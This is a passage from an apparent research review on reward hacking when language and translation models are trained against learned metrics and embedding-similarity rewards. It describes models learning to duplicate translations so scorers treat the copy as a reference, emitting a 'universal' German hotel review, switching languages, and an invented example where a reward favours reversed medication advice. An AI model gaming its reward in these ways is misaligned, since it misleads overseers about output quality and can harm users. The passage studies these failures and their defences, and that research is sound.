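In this training method, the model wrote eight translations of each sentence and learned from the one with the highest score. Bad outputs were rare at first, but when they scored highest, the model learned to write more of them. When NLLB was trained this way to translate between English, Ukrainian and Czech, its BLEURT score fell from 59.4 to 41.4. COMET, which also compares translations with references, rose from 71.2 to 73.6, even though many outputs were in the wrong language. Rejecting outputs that were in the wrong language or had an unusual length raised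 BLEURT to 65.9 instead.

*MetricX-24* (2024) describes a later scorer whose developers added artificial examples of failures to its training data, including missing content, repetition and unrelated text. This made it more robust than its predecessor, but Liu and colleagues still found serious gaps when they used it for *Mending the Holes*. Their main example is an English sentence about making gymnastics safe, which the model was supposed to translate into Chinese:

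| Output | xCOMET (best is 100) | MetricX (best is 0, worst is −25) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese translation, written twice | 89.97 | −2.91 |
| Korean translation | 97.90 | −2.36 |
| English paraphrase | 99.19 | −3.08 |
| Chinese translation with an invented addition | 81.06 | −2.05 |

(The paper prints a minus sign before 99.19, presumably by mistake.)

Liu and colleagues don't give the score of a correct translation, so this example doesn't show that the bad outputs scored higher than a good one. But all four have serious faults and still score in the top eighth of MetricX's scale. In another example, a Chinese translation that invented details about the company Ring scored −3.70, while an English paraphrase of the English source scored −0.66.

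The repeated translation exploits these scorers' input format. Both can also take a reference, which the software adds to the end of the input. When the model writes its translation twice, the scorer can treat the second copy as a reference that matches the first perfectly. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned to do this in every output. Liu and colleagues didn't see it in the 8-billion-parameter models they trained.

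### How WALAR closes the gaps

WALAR is Liu and colleagues' method for training translation models on text in one language at a time, without translated pairs. Its reward is

r = −25 if the output is in the wrong language, and otherwise MetricX + 20 × F1

The F1 score measures how well the words of the source and the output correspond. BGE-M3, the encoder from the Thai legal experiments, gives each word an embedding that depends on its sentence. Each source word gets weights that add up to one over the output's words, and each output word gets weights over the source's words. A pair of words counts as aligned if its weight is above 0.001 in both directions. Precision is the number of aligned pairs divided by the number of words in the output, and recall is the same number divided by the number of words in the source.

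Suppose the source has ten words. A good translation also has ten, with nine aligned pairs, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.9. If MetricX scores it −3, the reward is −3 + 20 × 0.9 = 15. A padded translation has the same nine pairs but twenty words, which lowers precision to 0.45 and F1 to 0.6. Even if MetricX scores it higher, at −2, its reward is only −2 + 20 × 0.6 = 10. Leaving words out lowers recall, which also reduces F1 and the reward.

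Word alignment lets the model raise its reward by leaving some words untranslated, because a word copied from the source aligns perfectly with itself. Liu and colleagues found that their language classifier often missed such mixed-language text, so they added a second tool that finds and masks the foreign passages before the alignment is scored.

The language check is also stricter than the one in the first Tibetan experiment. MetricX can't go below −25 and F1 can't be negative, so an output the classifier rejects can't outscore one it accepts.

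### What each part of WALAR adds

Liu and colleagues trained the multilingual model LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca with different parts of the reward. They measured overlap with reference translations using spBLEU, which applies BLEU to pieces of words so that it works across scripts. Their version of xCOMET also used references and gave the minimum score to any output in the wrong language.

| Reward | Wrong language | Average tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET |
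|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 7.7% | 83 | 17.3 | 65.0 |
| MetricX | 92.4% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 4.0% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| WALAR | 4.4% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |

The reference translations average 62 tokens. (The paper's separate table for this comparison implies an xCOMET of 67.6 for the untrained model, but that doesn't change the ranking.)

Training with MetricX alone destroyed the model's ability to translate into the requested language. The language check fixed that, but spBLEU was still lower than before training. Adding word alignment raised spBLEU by 6.4 points. The paper describes WALAR as best on both measures, though the version without alignment scores slightly higher on xCOMET. If Liu and colleagues had relied on xCOMET, they would have concluded that alignment was unnecessary.

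They attribute the low spBLEU without alignment to added content. But the untrained model's outputs were slightly longer on average and still had a higher spBLEU, so length can't be the only reason. The model may also have drifted towards looser wording that MetricX rates highly.

WALAR's reward doesn't use reference translations, but the team used them when designing the method. They tested six values for the weight on alignment. Raising it from 0 to 5 increased spBLEU from 12.9 to 18.3 and slightly improved xCOMET. Going from 5 to 20 added another 1.4 points of spBLEU but lowered xCOMET by 1.5 points. At 25, spBLEU dropped to 16.7. The team chose 20 because it had the highest spBLEU, which they could only calculate with references. They also used references to select language pairs that were neither too easy nor too hard, although skipping this step made little difference.

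### Results over 1,414 language directions

The main test covers 1,414 translation directions, into and out of seven languages (English, Arabic, Turkish, Hindi, Russian, Chinese and Swahili). WALAR raised average spBLEU by 2.2 points for LLaMAX, 1.0 for TranslateGemma-4B and 0.5 for Qwen3-8B, the three models it was tried on. Gemini 3 Flash, which was also given the references, rated LLaMAX's translations 57 out of 100 on average before WALAR and 67 after.

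People also compared LLaMAX's translations before and after training. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR model's version in 42% of cases and the original model's in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. The rest were ties. These preferences are the best evidence that the gains are real, because exploiting a flaw in MetricX wouldn't make people prefer a translation.

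Some of the improvement comes from the model using the right language more often. For translation into Swahili, the share of outputs in Swahili rose from 83% to nearly 100%. If the extra Swahili outputs were as good as the others, this alone would raise xCOMET from 53.7 to about 64, and the score after training was 62.2. The same calculation for spBLEU gives a rise from 13.2 to about 16, but the score reached 17.2, so the translations probably improved in other ways too.

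Much of the benefit also doesn't require reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues had LLaMAX write 32 translations of each sentence, chose the one with the highest WALAR reward, and trained the model on the chosen translations with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This gave 70% of reinforcement learning's gain in spBLEU, but only 36% of its gain in xCOMET.

WALAR's results also look less impressive next to a dedicated translation system. The 1.3-billion-parameter NLLB model, about a sixth the size of LLaMAX, scored 24.3 on spBLEU, while LLaMAX with WALAR scored 19.5. Their xCOMET scores were nearly equal. The paper's claim to beat the strongest earlier model applies to language models of the same size.

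### Keeping some influence from references

Another way to limit gaming is to keep a reference in part of the reward. In *Translation with Thought* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model trained only on learned quality scores earned higher rewards while its BLEU score fell quickly, because it was writing vague paraphrases and copying words from the source. When the reward also included BLEU against a reference, both scores improved. BLEU penalises vague paraphrases and copied words because they share few phrases with a good reference.

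Google uses a mixture of this kind for TranslateGemma, one of the models that WALAR later improved. According to the Google Translate Research Team's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), its reward combines two quality estimation models, letter overlap with machine-written references, a judge of how natural the text sounds, and a general reward model. Professional translators marked errors in ten language pairs. The 27-billion-parameter version did better than the Gemma 3 model it was built from in seven pairs and about equally well in the two pairs with German as the target. It did worse when translating from Japanese into English, because it mistranslated more names. The model also had a long round of SFT, and the human evaluation doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of training with the reward.

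Han, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Free Post-Training of Open Large Language Models for Multilingual Machine Translation*, used a reward without references and limited its effect after training. They trained translation models for 46 languages, and the reward was the average of xCOMET and COMETkiwi, or zero if the output was in the wrong language. They then averaged each parameter's values from before and after this training. Like Su and colleagues' last round of SFT, this restores some of what the model learned from human or synthetic translations, but without further training.

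Averaged over three model sizes, the midpoint models scored 1.2 points lower on spBLEU than the models before reinforcement learning, and 1.2 points higher on xCOMET with references. Without the midpoint averaging, spBLEU would have fallen by about 4.8 points, while xCOMET would have been only about half a point higher. Han and colleagues regard the spBLEU loss as less informative because spBLEU penalises valid alternative wordings. That's a fair criticism, but xCOMET was half of the training reward, and WALAR's ablation shows that it can rise while a model gets worse in ways that spBLEU detects. Human comparisons would better settle whether the models improved.

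### Averaging LaBSE and COMETkiwi

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, combined the embedding approach with quality estimation. Their reward is the average of a COMETkiwi score and the LaBSE cosine similarity between the source and the translation. They used it to train NLLB separately to translate from English into each of 13 languages.

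On 5,060 translations into four of the languages, the LaBSE and COMETkiwi scores correlated at only 0.528. The paper takes this as evidence that they measure different aspects of quality, but two noisy measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly. A more direct test used six versions of each translation, from a human one down to nonsense, and found that mixing the scores helped slightly. Leaving out Tibetan, the average correlation with the correct ranking (ignoring signs) was 0.90 for LaBSE, 0.91 for COMETkiwi and 0.93 for the mixture.

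For Tibetan, the correlation was 0.89 for LaBSE and 0.12 for COMETkiwi, so half of the reward was close to noise. Training still raised the smaller model's chrF++ by 3.0 points, to about 26, at the best checkpoint. In a longer run of 10,000 steps, the score eventually fell below 2. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the outputs' rewards became nearly equal, so GRPO magnified tiny differences between them. An unreliable COMETkiwi score would make those differences even less meaningful. Because training can collapse this way, a team needs an outside measure to decide when to stop, and chrF++, the one used here, requires reference translations.

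At the best checkpoints, chrF++ rose in all 13 languages, with the largest gain, 5.0 points, in Traditional Chinese. In a small blind comparison with 50 sentences per language and one annotator per sentence, annotators preferred the trained model's Traditional Chinese in 68% of cases and the original model's in 8%. They had no clear preference in Turkish, Polish or Bengali, even though chrF++ for Bengali had risen by 2.0 points.

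## Translations that score well against every reference

Including a reference in the reward makes some of these tricks harder. But if the reward compares outputs to the reference using a learned metric, training can find outputs that score highly against any reference. The clearest evidence comes from translation systems trained before GRPO existed, using minimum risk training.

### Minimum risk training

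Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, wanted to train neural translation systems directly on the metrics that researchers used to judge them. For a source sentence x with reference y*, the risk is the average loss over the model's possible translations, weighted by their probabilities:

risk = Σ P(y | x) × Δ(y, y*)

The loss Δ can be any measure of disagreement with the reference, such as negative BLEU. In the paper's example, three candidates have losses of −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

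The method can't sum over every possible translation, so it samples up to 100, adds the reference, and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. Each update then shifts probability toward candidates whose loss is below the weighted average. GRPO is similar, but it leaves out the reference and divides each candidate's difference from the average by the standard deviation.

Training on BLEU improved Chinese-to-English translation by up to 7.2 BLEU points. Two people compared 100 translations from before and after training. One preferred the new translation in 54% of cases and the old one in 22%, and the other preferred the new one in 53% and the old one in 25%. From English into French and German, the gains were only about 1.5 BLEU points.

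### Embedding similarity as the loss

Wieting, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond BLEU*, replaced BLEU with embedding similarity, several years before RLSR. Their encoder averages the embeddings of a sentence's word pieces, so it ignores word order. With cosine similarity alone, the model learned to write long sentences and repeat words. Penalising only excess length made the outputs too short, so the final reward penalises any difference in length:

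reward = LP^0.25 × cos(output, reference), with LP = e^(1 − longer length / shorter length)

The small exponent makes this penalty mild. An output twice as long as the reference loses only 22% of its reward.

They translated four languages into English, and people rated 200 translations per language from 0 to 5:

| Source language | BLEU before | BLEU after similarity training | Human rating before | Rating after BLEU training | Rating after similarity training |
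|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 27.5 | 28.6 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Czech | 17.0 | 17.6 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 1.02 |
| Russian | 17.9 | 18.4 | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.31 |
| Turkish | 14.5 | 15.5 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.78 |

Training on similarity raised BLEU more than training on BLEU did in all four languages. But the systems were weak (a rating of 1 means that the topic is right but the meaning is wrong), and only the Russian improvement over the starting model was statistically significant.

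For Turkish, BLEU and embedding similarity both rose, but human ratings fell by a fifth because the model repeated itself. Wieting and colleagues suspect that the reward works only if the starting model is reasonably good. The length penalty can't help when a repetitive output is about as long as the reference.

### A hotel review for every sentence

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, used minimum risk training to look for faults in the metrics themselves. They trained translation models in both directions between English and German, Chinese and Finnish, then continued training each one on a single metric. The metrics were:

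- BLEU and BERTScore, which match words or tokens.
- BLEURT, COMET and UniTE, which learned from human ratings. The team tried UniTE both with and without the source text.
- BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model would generate one text from another. For translations into English, it compares the output with the reference. For the other directions, the team had it compare the output with the source.

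For each run, they kept the version of the model that scored highest on its own metric. These are the changes from English to German, relative to the score before this training:

| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, without source | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
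| UniTE, with source | +21.7% | −39.1% | −4.3% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

(COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.)

The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating. Its most common output was a German hotel review that praises the location and the staff twice and contains the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit" (roughly "help-helpful"). It gave this review for 689 of the 3,003 test sentences and a nearly identical one for another 386. BLEURT scored the review 0.87 against the reference "123", 0.90 against "a" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

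Yan and colleagues call such outputs universal translations. They used entropy to measure how varied the outputs were. The human translations had an entropy of 11.55 bits, the maximum for 3,003 sentences, so no two were the same. The BLEURT model's outputs had an entropy of 6.58 bits, equivalent to only 96 equally common sentences.

Training with BARTScore produced cruder translations of this kind. From German to English, the most common output was "Mallorca!" repeated over and over. Training with a variant that scores only how probable the reference is given the output produced universal suffixes, which are pieces of text that can follow a correct translation without lowering its score.

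Training on BLEURT failed in some directions, with BLEU falling by 97% from English to Chinese and by 51% from English to Finnish. It stayed stable in all three directions into English, where BLEU fell by 1% to 7% and COMET rose. Training on BARTScore collapsed in every direction except Finnish to English.

The experiments hardly tested BLEU and BERTScore, the two metrics that look most robust. Each reached its highest score within 300 updates and barely improved, whereas BLEURT took 5,750 updates to peak from English to German. COMET and UniTE improved much more without collapsing. Training on them lowered BLEU, which may reflect freer wording, as Yan and colleagues suggest, or worse translations. The study had no human ratings to show which.

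### Why these outputs, and how to prevent them

Yan and colleagues propose two causes, one in the training data and one in how the metric works. The English-German training set contains many similar hotel reviews, so a translation model can easily produce one, and BLEURT's training data overlaps with this kind of text. BARTScore gives high scores to text that a language model assigns high probability, and after several repetitions of "Mallorca!", another is very probable.

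The first explanation accounts well for why training found a hotel review instead of some other text, but less well for why BLEURT gives the review 0.90 against the single letter "a". Removing the reviews from the translation data and repeating the training would test the explanation directly, but the paper doesn't do this.

They tried two repairs on the English-German model. The first mixes the risk with the ordinary SFT loss on the reference:

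loss = λ × risk + (1 − λ) × SFT loss

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared, scores on the learned metrics rose, and BLEU and BERTScore held steady. Wieting and colleagues used a similar mixture, with λ between 0.6 and 0.8, but their Turkish model still produced repetitive text, so the mixture doesn't always work.

The second repair trains on two metrics at once. Adding either BERTScore or COMET to BLEURT brought the entropy back to 11.55. The paper credits the success of the repairs to word-level information, which the SFT loss and BERTScore both provide. But BLEURT and COMET both score whole sentences, and combining them also worked. A simpler explanation is that a bad output has to score well on both metrics to earn a high reward, and the hotel review scores well only on BLEURT.

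### When training on BLEURT did no obvious harm

Two years earlier, Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, had trained on BLEURT and concluded that the translations improved. They translated German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. For each sentence, the model produced ten candidates, and the loss compared the ones with the highest and lowest BLEURT scores:

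loss = max(0, m − s(best) + s(worst))

Here s is the model's own score for a candidate. Once the best candidate leads the worst by the margin m, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect.

BLEURT rose for all four languages. BLEU fell for three of them, and for Japanese it fell from 28.8 to 20.8. People then compared translations from German, Russian and Japanese before and after training:

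| Quality | BLEURT model better | Tie | Starting model better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (relevance of meaning) | 24% | 54% | 22% |
| Fluency | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Coverage (nothing missing) | 23% | 60% | 17% |

These results are weak evidence of improvement. They cover at most 150 sentences, so the lead in coverage is about 35 wins to 26, which could easily be chance. A model trained on BLEU did better on adequacy against the same starting model, winning 26% of comparisons and losing 16%. For Japanese, the BLEURT model lost slightly more often on adequacy than it won. Still, the study shows that training on BLEURT doesn't always end in collapse, since annotators would have noticed if the model had answered everything with a hotel review.

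The two studies' results don't conflict. The studies differ most obviously in target language. Shu and colleagues translated only into English, and Yan and colleagues also found BLEURT stable when translating into English. From German to English, the one direction both tested, Yan and colleagues' BLEURT score peaked after 100 updates, with BLEU down by just 1.3%.

The studies also used different versions of BLEURT, and the 2021 loss probably optimizes the reward less strongly because of its margin. The stopping rule probably doesn't explain the difference, since both studies kept the model with the highest reward. That rule wouldn't prevent the problem either, because it selects a model once the model has found a universal translation. Separating the effects of the loss and the language would require training an English-German model on BLEURT with the 2021 loss.

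### Current metrics and language models

Newer metrics still give high scores to outputs that aren't translations. *Remedy-R* (2025) tested several of them on deliberately bad outputs and reports that xCOMET gave an empty translation 73.8 out of 100 and a copy of the source 82.0. LLaMAX's real translations averaged only 65.0 before Liu and colleagues trained it, though on different text. A model that handles a language badly might therefore get a higher reward for writing nothing than for trying to translate. But the test used fixed outputs, so it doesn't show that a model would learn to produce such outputs in training.

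Training experiments with current language models have produced other failures. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, used GRPO to train models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of a BLEURT score and a score from a Japanese readability formula. Llama-3.2-3B learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided Japanese altogether. In one example, it paraphrased the English source in English, which scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 on BLEURT. A real Japanese translation scored 0.40 for readability and 0.69 on BLEURT.

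The model was gaming the readability formula here, but BLEURT was supposed to prevent this, and it took only 0.12 off the score for failing to translate. GRPO made the problem worse by adding the two rewards before normalising them, which gives more influence to whichever varies more. If two unrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the advantage are 0.20 and 0.98. Ichihara and colleagues instead normalise each reward separately:

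advantage = Σ (Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ)) / std(Rᵢ)

Both correlations are then 0.71. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained Llama's translations to the original model's in only 35.6% of cases with ordinary GRPO, but in 68.8% with separate normalisation. The same imbalance could affect any reward that adds a language check or a length penalty to a similarity score.

A reward model can also be very accurate on ordinary translations and still fail as a training reward. *RIVAL* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained one to tell GPT-4o's subtitle translations from those of a smaller Qwen model, with 99.5% accuracy. When it was used as the reward for GRPO, the reward kept rising, but the policy invented content and ended up worse than a model trained with SFT. The reward model had been trained only on the policy's early mistakes. To fix this, *RIVAL* keeps retraining it on the policy's latest outputs and also has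 it predict BLEU.

Switching from translation metrics to general reward models doesn't look like a solution either. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) compared the translation metric COMETkiwi with the two best models on a hard test of choosing the better translation. COMETkiwi is older and much smaller, but it did about as well on German and better on Chinese.

None of these experiments produced a universal translation like the hotel review. They also didn't repeat Yan and colleagues' test with a current metric, which would mean using one such as xCOMET as the only reward and training until the score peaked.

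### Training and testing with related metrics

Teams that train on one metric often check the result with another. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, show why this may not be enough if the two metrics are related. They call it metric interference when the same metric, or a related one, is used both to shape a system's outputs and to evaluate them. Learned metrics tend to share training data and network designs, so they may also share weaknesses. Yan and colleagues had already noticed that scores from metrics built on the same underlying language model moved together during training.

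Pombal and colleagues mainly studied a way of choosing outputs without further training. A model writes 20 translations, and a metric is used to pick the one that agrees best with the rest. For English to Chinese, choosing with COMET raised the COMET score from 87.2 to 88.4 and the xCOMET score from 87.3 to 88.0, but lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. A team that checked the COMET gain only against xCOMET would have thought it was confirmed.

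Human judgements suggest that such confirmation can mislead. At WMT24, an annual translation competition, a system that chose its outputs with COMET was ranked first in all 11 language pairs by automatic metrics, but not by people. Pombal and colleagues expect interference to be weaker when a metric influences training than when it picks the outputs directly, but they leave training on metric preferences to future work.

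The MintAdjust correction estimates what COMET would have given a translation if nobody had used COMET to choose it. It learns to predict COMET scores from other metrics, using systems free of this interference. The benefit is small. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with human rankings of systems, the corrected score and plain COMET both reach 0.828 across all systems. Among the strongest systems, the correction raises agreement from 0.678 to 0.685. chrF, which measures letter overlap, does worse than either, reaching only 0.596 across all systems.

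Some researchers now take precautions. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation* (2025) selects translations with one metric and evaluates them with five others that use references and, for English to Japanese, with human ratings. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, who organised the next year's competition, warn in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that their automatic ranking may favour systems that use metrics to choose their outputs. They say the human ranking will replace it.

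## Why a similarity score can rise while the answer gets worse

Padded titles, copied sources and a German hotel review all earned high rewards for the same basic reason. Every score reflects both the quality of the output and the scorer's error. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, including those the scorer overrates. Once the policy can't easily write better answers, producing overrated ones may be the only way left to raise the reward.

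### Reversed instructions and changed doses

Cosine similarity depends so much on wording that a sentence and its negation can score as near-duplicates. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with the headline's negation. Across nine encoders, the paraphrase scored between 0.82 and 0.95 and the negation between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight encoders gave the negation the higher score, and the ninth scored the two equally.

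One headline is weak evidence, and the encoders did better on a larger set of sentence pairs. When people had rated two sentences as nearly equivalent, the encoders placed the second closer to the first than a negation of the first in 77% of cases. In the other 23%, a reward would favour the opposite of the reference over a good paraphrase.

A worse answer can score higher partly because reversing an instruction usually takes one word, while restating it changes most of the words. In the test texts that Frias (2026) wrote for *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their words with the original, and faithful rewordings shared about 6%. The rewording moved the embedding further than the reversal did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias matched the two for word overlap, the reversal usually moved it further. So the encoders represent negation, but wording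 affects the score more.

Frias also audited software that uses a cosine threshold to check that a rewritten instruction keeps its meaning. It accepted all 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one that turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96. The cosine was even worse at detecting changed quantities and "must" weakened to "should" than at detecting negation. The test sets were small and came from one project, but these are the kinds of errors that a similarity reward needs to penalise.

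Suppose a user asks about two medicines that interact dangerously, and the reference is "Do not take both medicines on the same day." The policy writes four answers. The cosines here are invented, but those for the reversal and the two rewordings lie within the ranges Cao measured:

| Output | Cosine | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Take both medicines on the same day. | 0.94 | +1.57 |
| You should avoid combining them. | 0.86 | 0.00 |
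| Using these together isn't safe. | 0.84 | −0.39 |
| Ask your doctor about your medicines. | 0.80 | −1.18 |

The update makes the dangerous answer more likely and one of the safe answers less likely. The reference itself would still score higher than the dangerous answer, because an exact match scores 1. But in this example, adopting the reference's wording raises the score by 0.08 to 0.10, while including the missing "not" raises it by only 0.06. Training may therefore teach the wording before the advice. At that stage, a model could answer a question about two new medicines in the right style but give the opposite of the correct advice.

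Encoders built for medicine don't necessarily handle negation better. *No means ‘No’* reports cosines of about 0.99 between affirmed and negated sentences for three biomedical encoders before further training. That figure may exaggerate their trouble with negation, because encoders not trained to compare sentences often give high cosines to most pairs.

A similarity score can also be high when two statements share wording but express different opinions. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026) tested three encoders on cases written by GPT-4o, in which one statement expressed the same view as the reference in different words and another expressed a different view in similar words. The encoders rated the statement with the different view as more similar 70% to 95% of the time.

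Embedding models also represent numbers poorly. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested whether 24 encoders give higher similarity to measurements that are closer in size. In the two encoders examined most closely, "2.5 kilograms" was more similar to "7.5 kilograms" than to "3 kilograms", probably because the first two look alike as text. On average, the encoders ranked pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

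Several of these encoders supplied rewards in earlier experiments. LaBSE scored 72.5% and BGE-M3 scored 69.9%. RLSR's large encoder, at 68.8%, did no better than its small one, at 69.7%. Opitz and Michail also tried weighting some of the numbers in an embedding more than others. This raised average accuracy by only 1.5 points, so the cosine formula isn't the main problem.

In a harder test, *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) paired questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two answers, one giving a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Thirteen encoders placed the right answer closer to the question 54% of the time. A reward should do somewhat better, because the reference normally contains the exact number and the encoder doesn't have to compare sizes.

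### The same errors across languages

*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) tests encoders on a task that closely resembles the job of a cross-lingual reward. Each encoder received a sentence in one of more than 275 languages, its English version, and an English version with one change of meaning. It passed if it placed the unchanged English version closer to the original sentence. Encoders detected negation most easily and had more trouble with swapped roles (who did what to whom), antonyms, and general words in place of specific ones.

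*Sentence Smith* (2025), an earlier English-only test, gave a different order. Encoders failed in 29% of negation cases and 21% of role-swap cases. The ranking evidently depends on the test sentences and the encoders, but every type of change caused some errors in both tests.

In ALEE, accuracy was also about 16% lower on paragraphs than on sentences, even though only one sentence in the paragraph had changed. A chatbot's answer often runs to several paragraphs, so one false sentence may lower its reward very little. Accuracy was also lower in languages with less training text, where a substitute for preference labels is most needed.

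An example in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) shows how little a negation can affect the similarity score of a long sentence. The multilingual encoder SONAR gave a cosine of 0.96 to two versions of a sentence about grants, one with "may" and the other with "may very well". Negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

### Same-language bias

Multilingual encoders also tend to place texts in the same language close together, regardless of their meaning. *LAReQA* (2020) called this tendency same-language bias. Encoders trained on translations can have it too. *Making Monolingual Sentence Embeddings Multilingual using Knowledge Distillation* (2020) found it in LaBSE but hardly any in two other encoders.

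An encoder's bias toward passages in the question's language can be large. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *LANGSAE EDITING*, searched a pool of 488 passages, each in ten languages, and counted all ten versions of the right passage as correct. With Chinese questions, the top 20 results from the encoder multilingual-e5-large included fewer than three of the ten, and about 17 were irrelevant passages in Chinese. With English questions, the top 20 included about seven of the ten, so the bias varies a lot between languages.

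Under GRPO, this bias does no direct harm when all the outputs for a prompt are in the same language, because subtracting the mean reward removes a bonus that every output receives. When the outputs differ in language, the bias favours those in the anchor's language. This helps when a Tibetan reference is the anchor for a Tibetan answer, but an English reference for a Swahili answer rewards drifting into English. When the anchor for a translation is its source text, the bias always favours the source language over the target language.

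A language check can catch a complete switch to English. It is less reliable at catching a few English words in a Swahili answer, and those words may still raise the answer's similarity to an English reference.

*What Drives Cross-lingual Ranking?* (Goworek, Macmillan-Scott and Özyiğit, 2025) reports that contrastive training reduces an encoder's language bias. On one collection of translated web passages, the encoder XLM-R initially had the right document among its top 100 results for 1.6% of queries. Contrastive training on queries and relevant documents raised this to 77.1%. This is another reason to doubt M2A's use of mT5, which had no such training.

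Researchers can also remove some of the language signal without retraining the encoder. In *Steering beyond Language*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) took embeddings from LLaMA-2-7B, a general language model not trained as an encoder. In 36.2% of comparisons, a sentence was closer to an unrelated sentence in the same language than to its true translation. To correct this, they embedded the same sentences in 15 languages and subtracted the average embedding of each set of translations from every embedding in the set. The remainder should mostly reflect language, since the translations share a meaning. They then found the 14 main directions in these remainders and removed them from the model's internal states.

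The score rose from 44.3 to 97.1 on one test of matching translations, but only from 25.4 to 49.4 on another that paired English with more than 200 languages, so plenty of misalignment remained. None of the reward experiments above used this kind of correction.

### How GRPO magnifies small errors

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so cosines of 0.81, 0.82, 0.83 and 0.84 give the same advantages as 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. The wider group might range from an answer on the wrong topic to a good one. The narrower group might contain four equally good answers with different phrasing, but GRPO reinforces its top answer as strongly as the top answer in the wider group.

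*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) analyses this by writing each reward as true quality plus noise. Let s be the standard deviation of true quality within a group and n that of the noise. If the two are unrelated, the correlation between an output's advantage and its true quality is

s / √(s² + n²)

Suppose n is 0.01. The correlation is 0.98 in a group where s is 0.05 and 0.45 in a group where s is 0.005, but the advantages are equally large in both. Without the division, the first group would have about 4.6 times as much influence on the model as the second. Dropping the division therefore stops a mostly random ranking from counting as much as a reliable one, though it doesn't make the second group's ranking any more accurate.

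With a learned reward model, dropping the division improved both the judged quality of the answers and their variety. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so cutting the standard deviation to a tenth raises the bound 100-fold, other things being equal. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found the same problem in image generation, where the scorer gave nearly identical images nearly identical scores. It calls the result an "illusory advantage" and attributes reward hacking to it.

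Similarity rewards are especially vulnerable to this problem because their scores often fall in a narrow range, such as the 55 to 70 that Su and colleagues saw with Thai titles. The range may also narrow as training succeeds and the policy's answers to a prompt become more alike. Real differences in quality then shrink, while the encoder's bias toward certain phrasings remains.

The encoder gives the same text the same score every time, and if it scores a certain phrasing too highly on one prompt, it may well do so on thousands. Random errors would mostly cancel out over a long training run, but these biases can add up.

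The division can also cancel the weight of a penalty. Suppose four answers have equal similarity and differ only in a length penalty. The shortest answer gets the same large positive advantage whether the penalty's weight is 0.2 or 0.002. According to *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (2026), Lee and colleagues (2026) showed that in tasks with checkable answers, length penalties on wrong answers can make GRPO training collapse. When every answer in a group is wrong, length may be all that distinguishes them, so even a small penalty can produce large advantages. Leaving out such groups or dropping the division can prevent the collapse.

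Magnifying reward differences doesn't always disrupt training. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained models to recommend items, with a reward based on how many of up to 40 people had named each item. After scaling, an item that one person named could earn the same advantage as one that all 40 named. In one run, the KL divergence from the starting model jumped from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But another model trained normally with the same scaling and a control on length, so the paper treats the equal-advantage calculation as a worst case.

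### The over-optimisation curve

How much harm these errors do also depends on how far training goes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with one reward model standing in for human judgement. They used its labels to train other reward models, trained policies on those, and followed the scores from both. For reinforcement learning, the true reward fitted

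true reward = d(a − b log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the logarithm is natural, and a and b are constants that depend on the experiment. A true reward of zero is the starting model's level. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the curve looks like this:

| d | KL divergence | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.31 |
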